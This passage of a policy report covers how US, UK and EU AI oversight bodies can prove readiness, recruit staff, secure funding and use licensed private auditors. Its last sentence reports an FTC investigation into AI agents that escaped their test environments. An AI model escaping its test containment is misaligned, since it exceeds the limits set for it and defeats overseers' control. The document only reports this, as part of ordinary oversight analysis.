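Companies give the strongest evidence that an agency is ready when they delay a release or accept an expensive change because of its findings. An inexpensive fix shows less, since the company would probably want to make it anyway. Praise from the industry is ambiguous because companies might like an agency for being competent or for being lenient, so assessors should look for firms that dislike a result but accept the method.

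Assessors could count how many of the agency's technical findings survive a court challenge, leaving aside cases lost on procedure. A perfect record over three cases is weak evidence that the agency is ready, especially if it has settled every difficult case.

Other governments show trust in an agency by using its results in place of their own, as medicines regulators routinely do. Owusu-Asante and colleagues found that in 2023 South Africa's regulator took an average of 243 working days to approve a new active substance after a full review. For products that a trusted regulator had already approved, it took 102 days with a shortened review and 32 when it mainly verified the other regulator's work. For an AI agency, the equivalent would be a foreign government accepting the agency's test of a model instead of running its own.

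Governments can also mistake membership of a group for evidence that an agency is ready. For years, WHO and international buyers of medicines relied on a list of "stringent" regulators that was based largely on membership of an international standards group before October 2015. *WHO-listed authorities (WLA) framework* records complaints that this list had no transparent evaluation behind it, admitted no new members and favoured rich countries. The WHO-listed authority designation is meant to replace it. AI institutes similarly risk trusting one another just because they belong to the same network.

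### How the AI bodies would do

Britain's AISI would come closest to passing a readiness test for evaluation, but it would fall short because it depends on voluntary access. CAISI has too few testers, and outsiders can't check whether its results are repeatable because it doesn't publish its assessments. The EU AI Office would pass a test for gathering information but hasn't yet shown that it can carry out evaluations.

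None of the three bodies would qualify for an approval duty, and no law has given them one. Only the EU has a power matching emergency orders, and nobody outside the Commission knows how quickly it could act. All three bodies lack the strongest evidence of credibility, since no court has ruled on their technical findings and no company is known to have given up a major release because of such a finding.

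### Gaming the test, or never passing it

When money or power depends on passing a test, people will prepare for the test. Interviewees for *WHO-listed authorities (WLA) framework* described politicians and manufacturers pushing for their national regulators to be listed by WHO because listing would help local companies sell abroad. The laws that governments offered the IAEA as proof of readiness are a milder form of the same behaviour. They fit what Pritchett and colleagues call isomorphic mimicry, which means copying the outward form of a working institution without its function. An AI agency might similarly write excellent procedures for tests it has never run.

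Trial runs, planted flaws and outside assessors make this harder, but they cost money and take experts away from their regular work. One regulator called its evaluation for WHO listing "a very heavy process". An AI office with 30 specialists couldn't spare many for a review on that scale, so its test would need to be much shorter and cover one duty at a time.

The more serious objection to a readiness test is that it could delay new duties. Moe's work suggests a tactic in which opponents keep an agency small and then cite its size as a reason to wait, and a test would give them an official way to do this. Companies could also make an agency fail the test by refusing access to their models, so an agency should never need to have that access before it is given the power to demand it. The test should instead check whether the agency can use that power safely.

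Delay may also make later action harder. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, summarises a model by the economist Steven Callander in which the longer policymakers wait to learn about a new industry, the less chance they have to act before it gains enough political power to shape its own regulation. Wallsten still thinks that rules based on poor understanding can do lasting damage, and wants more research before governments settle on any. But he also observes that AI advances faster than institutions can describe it. An agency that passed its readiness test in January might be unable to evaluate the models released in June, so complete readiness could be an impossible requirement.

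The nuclear comparison is misleading here because a country that isn't ready for nuclear power can postpone the danger by waiting to build its reactor. AI companies will release models whether or not the regulator has passed a test, much as people went on buying medicines in countries at level 1. The right comparison is therefore between an unready agency and no agency. Testers who catch half of the dangerous flaws are worth having if a missed flaw leaves the public no worse off than it would be without testing. That is often true of evaluation but less true of approval, where an unready agency also delays safe products and may officially endorse dangerous ones.

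An agency that fails a readiness test should get a smaller duty and a dated plan that names the missing staff or equipment and who is responsible for supplying them. For example, an agency that can't yet evaluate 30 models a year could start with the ten most capable. Those who write the readiness trigger into law will have to decide whether a failed test can delay a power, and for how long. At the least, nobody who gains from a fail should make the final judgement, including the ministers who set the agency's budget.

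## How can a new AI body get the staff and money it needs?

A new AI body has to recruit from the companies it will oversee, and those companies pay far more than most governments allow. A government can narrow the pay gap for a few specialists at modest cost. In the United States, getting the money on time has been harder. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began its 2027 budget year in October 2026 on temporary funding, while proposals for its yearly budget ranged from $15 million to $100 million.

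### Pay in government and at AI companies

In 2025 the standard federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in Washington. NIST has its own pay bands, and its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* budgeted $143,913 or $169,279 each for 31 of 34 new CAISI employees, including AI research scientists and senior specialists in cyberattack. In 2025 leading AI developers commonly advertised $300,000 to $500,000 for research engineers, plus shares that could be worth more than the salary. A tester who moved from a developer to CAISI could easily lose more than half their income.

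FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, acknowledged at a House hearing in July 2026 that the people CAISI needs could easily earn more elsewhere. He said CAISI should recruit them for "tours of duty".

Britain's experience suggests that a government doesn't have to match company pay. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 (roughly $193,000), made up of a civil service salary and an allowance for scarce skills. That is close to the American ceiling, yet AISI has hired more than 100 technical staff. Its budget, computing power and the government's interest in its findings probably attract people who would turn down a similar salary at a neglected office.

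A few posts may still need higher pay, because only a handful of people can lead certain kinds of test. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), the CAISI bill that the House Science Committee approved in June, would let the Commerce Department pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice president's official salary, about $290,000. Paying all 15 that much instead of $195,200 would add about $1.4 million a year. Roll Call reported that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the limit of 15 but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number.

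### Ways round the usual hiring rules

Higher pay, direct hiring and fixed terms can all help a new AI body recruit people whom the ordinary civil service would miss. American agencies can already pay some senior scientists up to about $225,000 in special posts outside the standard pay scale. Direct hiring lets an agency make an offer sooner by skipping the usual ranking of applicants, but it doesn't raise the salary. Fixed terms suit people who would serve for two years but don't want a government career.

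A secondment brings in someone who keeps a job elsewhere. The main American scheme covers universities, state governments and many non-profit organisations, but not ordinary companies. CAISI could use it to borrow a tester from a non-profit laboratory but not from OpenAI. Hiring contractors is often quickest, because a company that already employs the specialists can start as soon as it signs the contract.

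| Route | Cost in loyalty | Security clearance | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special pay | Colleagues on ordinary pay may resent it | No quicker | Recruits from developers may hold shares they have to sell |
| Direct hiring | Little effect | Often becomes the longest wait | Less time to examine an applicant's ties |
| Fixed terms | Staff look for their next job before the term ends | The wait can use up much of the term | The next employer may be a company they are testing |
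| Secondments | Staff expect to return to their employer | Borrowed staff need it too | The home employer may take money from developers |
| Contractors | Knowledge leaves when the contract ends | The contractor's staff need it too | The contractor may also work for developers |

Slow security clearance is a particular problem for staff on short terms. If a recruit on a two-year term waits six months for permission to see classified material, they can't do CAISI's most sensitive work for a quarter of the term. They can test models against public information in the meantime, but usually can't compare the results with what the intelligence agencies know about attackers. An agency can shorten this gap by starting the checks before the term begins.

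Recruits who own shares in AI developers can face another delay, because American law generally bars officials from working on a matter that affects the value of shares they own. A former employee of a developer can easily sell listed shares, and the government can let them defer the tax on the gain. But shares in a private company may be hard to sell, so an otherwise ideal recruit may be unable to work on the models they know best.

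Contractors can build tests, run them and maintain the computers, but only officials, who answer to the public and have no other clients, should decide whether a company has broken a rule. A draft bill would set a similar limit. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office, temporary fellows, consultants and contractors doing AI work for an agency would have to certify that they will not perform "inherently governmental functions", and the agency's head would also have to sign.

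A new office probably needs both a permanent core of managers and test designers and other staff on fixed terms. The permanent staff preserve the methods and records, and the fixed-term staff bring recent experience of how developers work. An office that relies mainly on two-year terms would have to replace about half of its fixed-term staff every year.

### A special hiring system that took seven years

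The US Department of Homeland Security has tried the most ambitious solution, a separate personnel system. Congress authorized the department to build one for cybersecurity staff in December 2014, and the department opened its Cybersecurity Talent Management System almost seven years later, in November 2021.

The system sets pay according to a person's skills instead of the job's grade. Applicants show their skills in tests and simulated work, so someone without a degree or long government service can earn a high salary. The department can pay up to the vice president's salary, and more in rare cases. Officials planned to hire 150 people through the system in 2022 but missed that target.

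A count of hires can't show whether the system attracted better people or whether some would have joined anyway. But the long delay is a clear warning for AI bodies. The department had to write regulations, design the tests and set up a new pay structure before it could use its new authority. A small AI office would do better to borrow a system that already works, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did with the Treasury's finance and purchasing systems.

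### The cost of a fully staffed CAISI

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has made the most detailed public estimate of what CAISI needs. It budgeted for two versions of the centre, based on the tasks in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A limited CAISI, at $26 million a year, would run basic tests for the most serious risks and write some standards, but have little time for work with industry or other countries. A fully equipped CAISI would carry out all its tasks for $84 million.

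IFP starts with the top of the standard pay scale, $195,200. An employee also costs the government benefits, office space, equipment and a share of the organisation's running costs. In NIST's 2025 budget, those internal operations cost 1.78 times as much as salaries alone, so IFP rounds up and multiplies by 1.8:

$195,200 × 1.8 = $351,360, or about $350,000

IFP divides the larger budget's main work into four parts. Dividing each part's funding by $350,000 gives a rough staff count, if nearly all the money goes on people.

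| Work | Yearly cost | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop tests and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor AI and run the tests | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings and work with industry and other countries | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52 million | About 149 |

The amounts beyond $52 million come from three additions:

1. IFP allows one leader or support worker for every six to ten technical staff. This means another 15 to 25 people, which brings the cost to between $57 million and $61 million.
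2. It adds 10% for other overheads, for a total of $63 million to $67 million.
3. It then adds 10% of that for contracts and grants and 8% for computing, which makes $74 million to $79 million.

That leaves $5 million to $10 million unexplained. IFP's written account gives no headcounts or itemised total, and refers readers to a spreadsheet for the full calculation. Extra support staff could explain the difference, but CAISI would need about 36 of them, or one for every four technical staff, which is a higher ratio than IFP's stated range.

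NIST requested $16.05 million to support 34 new posts, or $472,000 each. That is close to the figure from IFP's full budget, about $500,000 per person using its stated range for support staff. Both figures include contracts, equipment and computing as well as pay. Half a million dollars a post is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb, although IFP and NIST could both be missing the same costs.

The 8% that IFP allots to computing may be too low. It comes to only about $5 million a year, and tests in which an AI agent works for hours or days can use a great deal of computing power. IFP also expects the tests CAISI builds to last for many years before they need major updates, so that engineers can move from building tests to running them. This seems optimistic, because developers' models have become too capable for many tests within a year or two. If CAISI has to keep replacing its tests, the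 $24.6 million for developing them becomes a permanent cost.

However, IFP says CAISI could save money if other departments shared the work on biological and nuclear risks and industry did most general ability tests. IFP also advocates for CAISI, and in April 2026 it joined a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a campaign group, urging Congress to give NIST and CAISI more money. IFP's estimate is best read as the cost of the administration's own list of tasks, and a government that wanted CAISI to do less could spend less.

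### What Congress has done so far

| Source of the figure | Yearly amount | Posts at $500,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million, plus loan money | 20 |
| House committee's 2027 bill | Up to $15 million, including grants | Fewer than 30 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | 40 |
| IFP's limited CAISI | $26 million | 52 |
| Administration's 2027 request | $27 million | 54 |
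| IFP's fully equipped CAISI | $84 million | 168 |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million, plus fees | 200 or more |

The administration asked for $27 million for 2027, $16 million more than the $11 million that NIST counts as the base. IFP notes that officials prepared this request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which made large cyberattacks much easier to automate. NIST assumed that the 34 new posts would provide the equivalent of 25 full-time workers in the first year, because they would be empty for a quarter of it.

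With the increase, NIST expected to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029, compared with four and five without it. But CAISI can't meet this target, whatever its budget, while the June ban on publishing its assessments remains.

The House Appropriations Committee (2026) offered much less than the administration wanted. Its May report provides up to $15 million, so NIST could spend less. NIST must also use this money to run a grant programme on the security and location of AI chips, which could leave CAISI with less than $15 million for its existing work.

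The $20 million a year in the AI Security and Innovation Act wouldn't cover even IFP's limited version. At the July hearing, Obernolte again said close to $100 million was needed. Roll Call reported that the Science Committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a larger figure but wanted to avoid anything that might "undermine future progress on the bill". The reluctance to raise the figure seems to have been tactical, since the committee put off the question of money and then approved the bill unanimously.

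The same bill would close the new centre five years after enactment. The end date gives Congress a set time to review the centre's work, but it could deter people who want a long career there. More usefully, the bill would require a yearly report to Congress on gaps in the centre's staff, which would make it harder to hide a shortage until the centre fails to carry out one of its duties.

The Great American AI Act draft is much more generous. It would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, let CAISI pay technical experts more than the standard scale allows, and let it charge fees to large developers and to the private auditors it licenses. But it is only a discussion draft, and Congress would still have to appropriate the $100 million.

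By early December 2026 neither proposal had become law, and Congress hadn't settled CAISI's 2027 budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its funding bills only on 12 November, six weeks into the budget year. Federal agencies were relying on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* by the campaign group Stand Up for Science Foundation. Such laws generally limit agencies to the previous year's rate of spending and bar them from starting new programmes, so CAISI can't count on the extra posts yet.

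IFP suggests that the Commerce Department could find some of the money without Congress by shifting funds from NIST's other laboratories, using a fund for one-off investments, or having other agencies pay CAISI to run tests. But the laboratories have little to spare. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that they received $843.9 million for 2026, and that both the administration and the House committee proposed less than $730 million for 2027. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take more than 9% of either proposed amount.

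IFP also suggests a NIST Foundation, a charity that could accept money from industry and philanthropists to pay for fellowships and joint projects. This would suit training or open research, but if AI companies paid for the people who tested their models, outsiders would have good reason to doubt the results.

### Which source of money works best?

Yearly appropriations give elected politicians the most control, but they can arrive very late. President Trump signed the law containing CAISI's 2026 money on 23 January 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The budget year had begun almost four months earlier. NIST still needed an approved spending plan before it could use the money. According to Szakal's earlier *NIST Budget Update* (2025), officials write the plan, the Commerce Department and the White House budget office review it, and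 Congress approves it. Gates and Szakal reported that the 2026 plan was still under review on 27 March.

New staff at England's Building Safety Regulator took nine months to make a difference. If CAISI had begun recruiting on 28 March and its new staff had taken as long, its 2026 money would have started to produce results around the end of December, three months after the 2026 budget year ended.

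A complete lapse in funding can also drive away people an agency has already trained. Disputes over the Homeland Security budget left airport screeners without pay several times in late 2025 and spring 2026. The head of the Transportation Security Administration testified that many called out of work and others quit, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. AI specialists can find other work more easily than most screeners can.

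Multi-year funding, such as AISI's planned funding to 2029/30, makes recruitment easier, but a legislature can still reverse it. In 2022 Congress gave the US tax agency about $80 billion to spend over ten years, then took back more than $20 billion within two years.

A levy charges every company under supervision a share of the cost. The EU charges the largest online platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income to supervise them under the Digital Services Act. Because the formula uses profit, a platform that makes a loss can pay nothing. A levy on AI developers would need a different basis, such as revenue or the computing power used in training, since some of the biggest developers have made large losses.

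Companies can also challenge how their fees are calculated. Meta and TikTok took the EU to court, and in September 2025 judges annulled the decisions setting their fees because the Commission had set out the method in the wrong kind of legal act. The judges let the fees stand for up to a year while the Commission corrected the mistake. A legislature can avoid much of this risk by putting the formula in the original law.

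User fees pay for particular services, such as reviewing an application. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses both levies and user fees. It charges companies by the hour for licence reviews and inspections, and collects a yearly levy of around $5 million for each operating reactor. A 2019 law requires it to recover almost its whole budget through these charges, apart from some excluded activities.

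The nuclear fees protect taxpayers more than they protect the regulator. Congress still decides each year how much the commission may spend, and the fees repay the Treasury. A late or small appropriation can therefore restrict the commission even when companies are willing to pay. Hourly charges can also discourage newcomers, because a company with an unfamiliar design may pay for a long review before it has anything to sell. In 2024 Congress ordered a lower hourly rate for companies applying to build advanced reactors.

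| Source | Stability | Independence | Speed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | Low, with a risk of lapses | Politicians can use the budget to punish findings | Slow in the US, though Congress can act fast in a crisis |
| Multi-year settlement | Better, but reversible | Fewer chances to apply pressure | Fast once ministers agree |
| Levy | High if the formula is in law | Good if companies can't bargain over it | Slow, because officials must identify and bill the payers |
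| User fee | Varies with the number of applications | Depends on how the agency sets and spends it | Slow, because there is no income before the service begins |

### Do fees make regulators lenient?

Fees seem to bias a regulator most when the payer can switch to another regulator. American banks could once choose among several supervisors, each funded by fees from the banks it supervised. Washington Mutual provided 12% to 15% of the Office of Thrift Supervision's revenue, according to the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The office's examiners listed serious weaknesses at the bank for years, but their superiors took little formal action before it collapsed in 2008.

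In *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela looked for a pattern beyond this one bank and found that banks worth more to their supervisor in fees got more lenient treatment. To separate the effect of the fee from that of a bank's size, they used bends in the fee schedules, where the charge for each extra dollar of assets suddenly changes.

The evidence from medicines is harder to interpret because American drug fees came with review deadlines. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration disputed the data. Even if the finding is right, the cause could be the rush to meet the deadline, and funding reviews from taxes instead of fees wouldn't prevent that.

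An agency that charges companies by the hour for reviews earns more from a slow review than from a quick one, so a company may suspect that some of the agency's questions are unnecessary. A flat fee removes this incentive, but the agency loses money on difficult cases and may be tempted to cut them short.

AI companies couldn't leave a national regulator as easily as American banks could change supervisors, because they would have to stop selling in that country. But very few companies would be funding the regulator. If five developers shared an $84 million budget equally, each would pay $16.8 million and provide 20% of the regulator's income, a larger share than Washington Mutual provided to its supervisor. Losing one of these payments would be serious for the regulator, even though the sum would be small for the company.

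A well-designed levy can remove most of that pressure. The law could fix the total budget for several years and divide it among developers by a formula. If a developer left the market, the government would cover its share until the next calculation. The charge would never depend on a test result, and companies would have no say in how the regulator spent the money. The levy would still need public money as a backup, and the legislature could still cut the total.

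### What to pay for before a duty starts

A government should pay first for the people and equipment that take longest to put in place. The earliest hires should include someone who can run recruitment and purchasing, because technical staff can't join or buy computers without them. The Transportation Security Administration's recruitment contract showed how expensive a shortage of such people can be.

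Before an agency demands confidential documents, it needs secure storage, staff cleared to read them, rules on conflicts of interest and lawyers who can defend the demand. These could cost much less than a full testing programme, so the agency needn't wait years for the power to collect information.

An agency that must test models needs more money in advance. It has to build and try out its tests before the first company submits a model, and reserve enough computing power to run them. IFP's figures suggest that building tests takes almost twice as many people as running them, so a budget that rises only as models arrive would pay for the largest team too late. The agency also needs enough evaluators at the start to handle the expected workload, with some spare time for busy months. It can hire more evaluators as the number of models grows, provided the law or budget already guarantees the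 money.

A new agency can delay some spending. Of IFP's four kinds of work, sharing findings and working with industry and other countries ($10.2 million) is the easiest to phase in later, although a small part would have to start early so that companies knew how to submit their models. The agency can also put off hiring teams to defend large fines in court if it does not yet have the power to impose them.

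User fees can't easily pay for this preparation, because the agency has no service to charge for until its duty begins. Taxpayers could cover the first two or three years, and a levy on companies could take over once the agency supervises them. If a government wants companies to bear the whole cost, it can lend the agency the start-up money and recover it through the levy. Ofcom planned a similar repayment of the licence fees it used to prepare for online safety regulation.

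## Can private auditors make up for a shortage of government staff?

Private auditors can pay AI specialists far more than most governments can, and don't have to wait for a legislature to pass a budget. American lawmakers, officials and companies have therefore proposed giving them much of the work of checking AI developers. One design uses independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors licensed by the government. The other uses an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules under a supervising agency, as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does for American stockbrokers. Either could reduce the number of testers a government needs, but it would still need some of its own.

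### Licensed auditors

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, sets out the IVO design in detail. Trahan released a summary of an updated version in November, according to Targeted News Service, so some details may have changed. Under the July text, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the system would work as follows:

1. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department writes licensing rules within 180 days. Applicants must show that they are independent of the AI industry and explain how they will assess a developer's safety practices.
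2. Each very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, hires a licensed IVO. This duty starts up to a year after the first IVO with room for a client gets its licence.
3. The IVO examines the developer's records and systems and talks to its staff. At least every six months, it sends a report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time.
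4. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the IVO then gives an opinion on whether the response is adequate. The developer also publishes a redacted copy of the report.
5. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model.

The IVO cannot stop a release itself. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access or not answering its report. Rejecting the IVO's advice is not a listed breach, so a developer could do that without a fine unless the danger were serious enough for an emergency order.

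Developers in a lower tier would hire an auditor only to check that they follow their own published safety plan. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares this to checking that a student has answered the question, whereas an IVO must judge whether the argument is sound. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the IVO's benchmark is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private company would therefore be the first to make a judgement that is partly political.

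### An industry body with a supervisor

Google, its AI chief Demis Hassabis and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent all supported some version of a FINRA for AI in the summer of 2026. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, works out how one could operate:

1. Every American developer with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations joins. Foreign developers must obey the rules but get no vote.
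2. The body's technical staff draft rules and its board approves them. Independent members slightly outnumber industry members, as on FINRA's board, where the split is 12 to 10.
3. The supervising agency approves, edits or rejects each rule. It can also request a rule by a deadline and write its own if the body's answer is inadequate.
4. The body's examiners audit developers and test their models before deployment, including models for internal use only.
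5. The body imposes lighter sanctions, and the agency handles suspensions and large fines. A developer can appeal to the board, then to the agency and finally to a federal court.

| | Licensed IVOs | FINRA-style body |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The developer | Suppliers of computing power, who pass the cost on to customers |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer, from those with a licence | Nobody, since the body's own staff examine every member |
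| Who sees the results? | The developer and the Commerce Department, with a redacted copy for the public | The body and its supervisor (Thomas proposes no rule on publication) |
| Who can act on them? | The Commerce Secretary in an emergency, and federal and state attorneys general for breaches of procedure | The body first, then the supervising agency |

### The case for private auditors

Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, roughly five times the top of the standard federal pay scale. A private body funded by industry could pay that. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a government regulator the same pay and funding, but it never has.

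Private auditors may also be quicker to change their methods. Fathom, a group that promotes IVOs, argues that competing auditors would improve their tests as the science advances, whereas a law could lock in one method. Competition could also help officials compare methods, for example when two IVOs test similar models and only one finds a serious flaw.

Thomas also argues that a private board would be more independent, because the president can now remove the heads of American regulatory agencies at will but could not remove a private board. CAISI's experience in 2026 makes that independence attractive, though a hostile supervisor could still reject the board's rules and budget.

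Competition could weaken oversight because developers choose their own IVO. King expects them to avoid IVOs that are slow, incompetent or expensive, but they may avoid strict ones too. The government could revoke a lenient IVO's licence, but it would first have to notice the poor work. The July bill also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits after a catastrophe, so their main risk would be losing the licence.

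An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to make private auditors more reliable. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues changed this system for about half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. A government could likewise assign independent verification organizations (IVOs) to AI developers and pay them from a levy, but it would still need skilled staff to recheck their work.

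### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected Boeing employees approve much of the company's design work on the agency's behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

The FAA delegated more of the work to Boeing as the project went on, from 28 of 87 certification plans at first to 79 of 91 by November 2016. An international panel of aviation regulators found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff, while around 1,500 Boeing employees were acting for the agency.

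A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld important information. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that four Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure. FAA managers had also sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists on other safety questions.

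The transportation department's inspector general found that the FAA's engineers did not understand MCAS well, partly because Boeing had presented it as a minor change. The FAA relied on Boeing to point out which parts of the design needed a closer look.

An IVO should be harder to pressure, because its staff would not work for the developer and its report would reach the government without going through the developer first. But giving auditors good access can weaken their independence. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish what they find. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards calling this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited about 30 AI companies,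 also worries that such auditors would befriend the companies' staff. Yet he says auditors need to talk to people more than they need documents, so keeping them out of the building would make their work worse.

The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that ending delegation and doing all the work itself would take the agency about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individuals who act for it and examine the assumptions behind certain critical features before delegating the work. Both tasks require the government to employ experts.

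### Europe's shortage of medical device certifiers

The EU's system for medical devices is closer to the IVO design. The manufacturer of a riskier device chooses and pays a private certifier, called a notified body, and cannot sell the device without its approval. Under the old rules, a certifier kept approving the quality system of PIP, a French company that had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women received the implants. The EU adopted stricter rules in 2017 and made every certifier qualify again.

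National authorities and European Commission experts had to jointly assess each certifier that applied. Applications opened in November 2017, but the first certifier won approval only in January 2019. About 20 had qualified by May 2021, when the new rules took effect after a one-year delay caused by the pandemic.

Almost 23,000 certificates from the old system were due to expire by May 2024. The Commission reported that by October 2022 manufacturers had applied for 8,120 new certificates and certifiers had issued 1,990. It warned that patients could lose access to devices. In March 2023, lawmakers postponed the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others.

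Manufacturers were partly responsible for the delays, because many had not prepared their applications properly. But the EU had also created two queues, one of certifiers waiting for government assessors and another of manufacturers waiting for certifiers. Making it easier for certifiers to get licensed would have shortened both queues, but at the risk of another scandal like the one over PIP breast implants. An American IVO system would begin with no licensed auditors, whereas the EU began with dozens of experienced certifiers.

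### The experts a government would still need

The invented agency that needed at least 18 evaluators for 30 models a year, at 24 person-weeks each, gives a rough idea of the saving. Suppose instead that four private auditors do the evaluations, and the agency checks them:

- Repeating six evaluations in full takes 6 × 24 = 144 person-weeks.
- Reviewing the other 24 reports, at three weeks each, takes 72 person-weeks.
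- Licensing and inspecting four auditors, at 24 weeks each, takes 96 person-weeks.

That makes 312 person-weeks, or about eight evaluators working 40 weeks each, which cuts the testing staff the agency needs by more than half. But the auditors need 18 evaluators of their own, so the country now needs 26 in total. The agency must also compete with both the auditors and the developers to hire its eight.

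Some tasks are much easier to hand over than others. The shares below are a judgement based on the precedents, not measurements.

| Task | Share for private auditors | What the government keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that a company follows its own safety plan | Nearly all | Spot checks |
| Running established tests | Most | Repeating a sample, and tests that use secret intelligence |
| Designing new tests | About half | Comparing methods and setting a minimum |
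| Licensing and inspecting auditors | None | All of it |
| Deciding how much risk the public should accept | Advice only | The decision |
| Ordering a company to withdraw a model | Advice only | The order and its defence in court |

The government's remaining tasks need fewer but more senior people. An official who overrules an auditor has to understand the test well enough to explain what is wrong with it.

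The July version of the FRONTIER Act did little to provide such people. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates the under secretary's post. The bill authorised no money for the office, gave it no special hiring powers and gave it very little power to charge fees, though most of its rules were due within 180 days. The draft Great American AI Act, which came first, gave much of this work to CAISI and authorised money for it. The duty to hire an IVO depends on the first licence, so an office with too few staff to license anyone would postpone that duty indefinitely.

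A FINRA-style system would need an even more capable supervisor. Thomas would have it approve rules, hear appeals, inspect the industry body, decide which developers must join and regulate models that anyone can download. It must also be able to write a rule itself, or the industry body has little reason to act quickly. Thomas would build this agency around CAISI, which would first need many more staff. King also wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, so that both government and private auditors can use its methods.

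Congress has not settled the question. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that two of the three main bills in December relied on independent verification organizations (IVOs), while the third would put government evaluators inside the companies.

### The deadline of 31 December 2026

Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors before Congress passes any of these laws. On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed dates with President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then, according to the White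 House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Under the voluntary accord that the companies signed in September, the auditor must assess whether a company's controls are working and report to a committee of that company's board, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The company therefore hires the auditor, receives the findings and decides what to do about them. Press accounts mention no duty to publish the audit or send it to the government. The auditors have no deadline, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They may also arrive a month before the company has standards to check its controls against.

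*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the deadline has no basis in law, because the task force has no statutory authority and the accord carries no penalties. Trump called the accord morally binding, and a company that missed the deadline would break a public promise.

The task force may still build on the promise. Its chair, Jay Clayton, may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Thomas thinks the president could sponsor a voluntary version under existing law, but only Congress could make membership compulsory and the rules binding. The task force has 120 days from 15 October to settle how the government should handle AI, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). That period ends in mid-February,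 so officials may have few audit results to learn from.

Whether there are enough auditors depends on what companies ask them to do. Accounting and cybersecurity firms have plenty of people who can check that a company follows written procedures, but far fewer who can judge whether those procedures would contain a dangerous model. Krywko reports that the field has no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. Chiodo says an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. If each company's audit took 15 experts, auditing six companies would take 90, close to the number of technical staff Britain's AISI has built up over three years.

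The Federal Trade Commission is investigating METR, an experienced non-profit that tests advanced models, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, over AI agents that escaped their test environments. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the task force's leaders.

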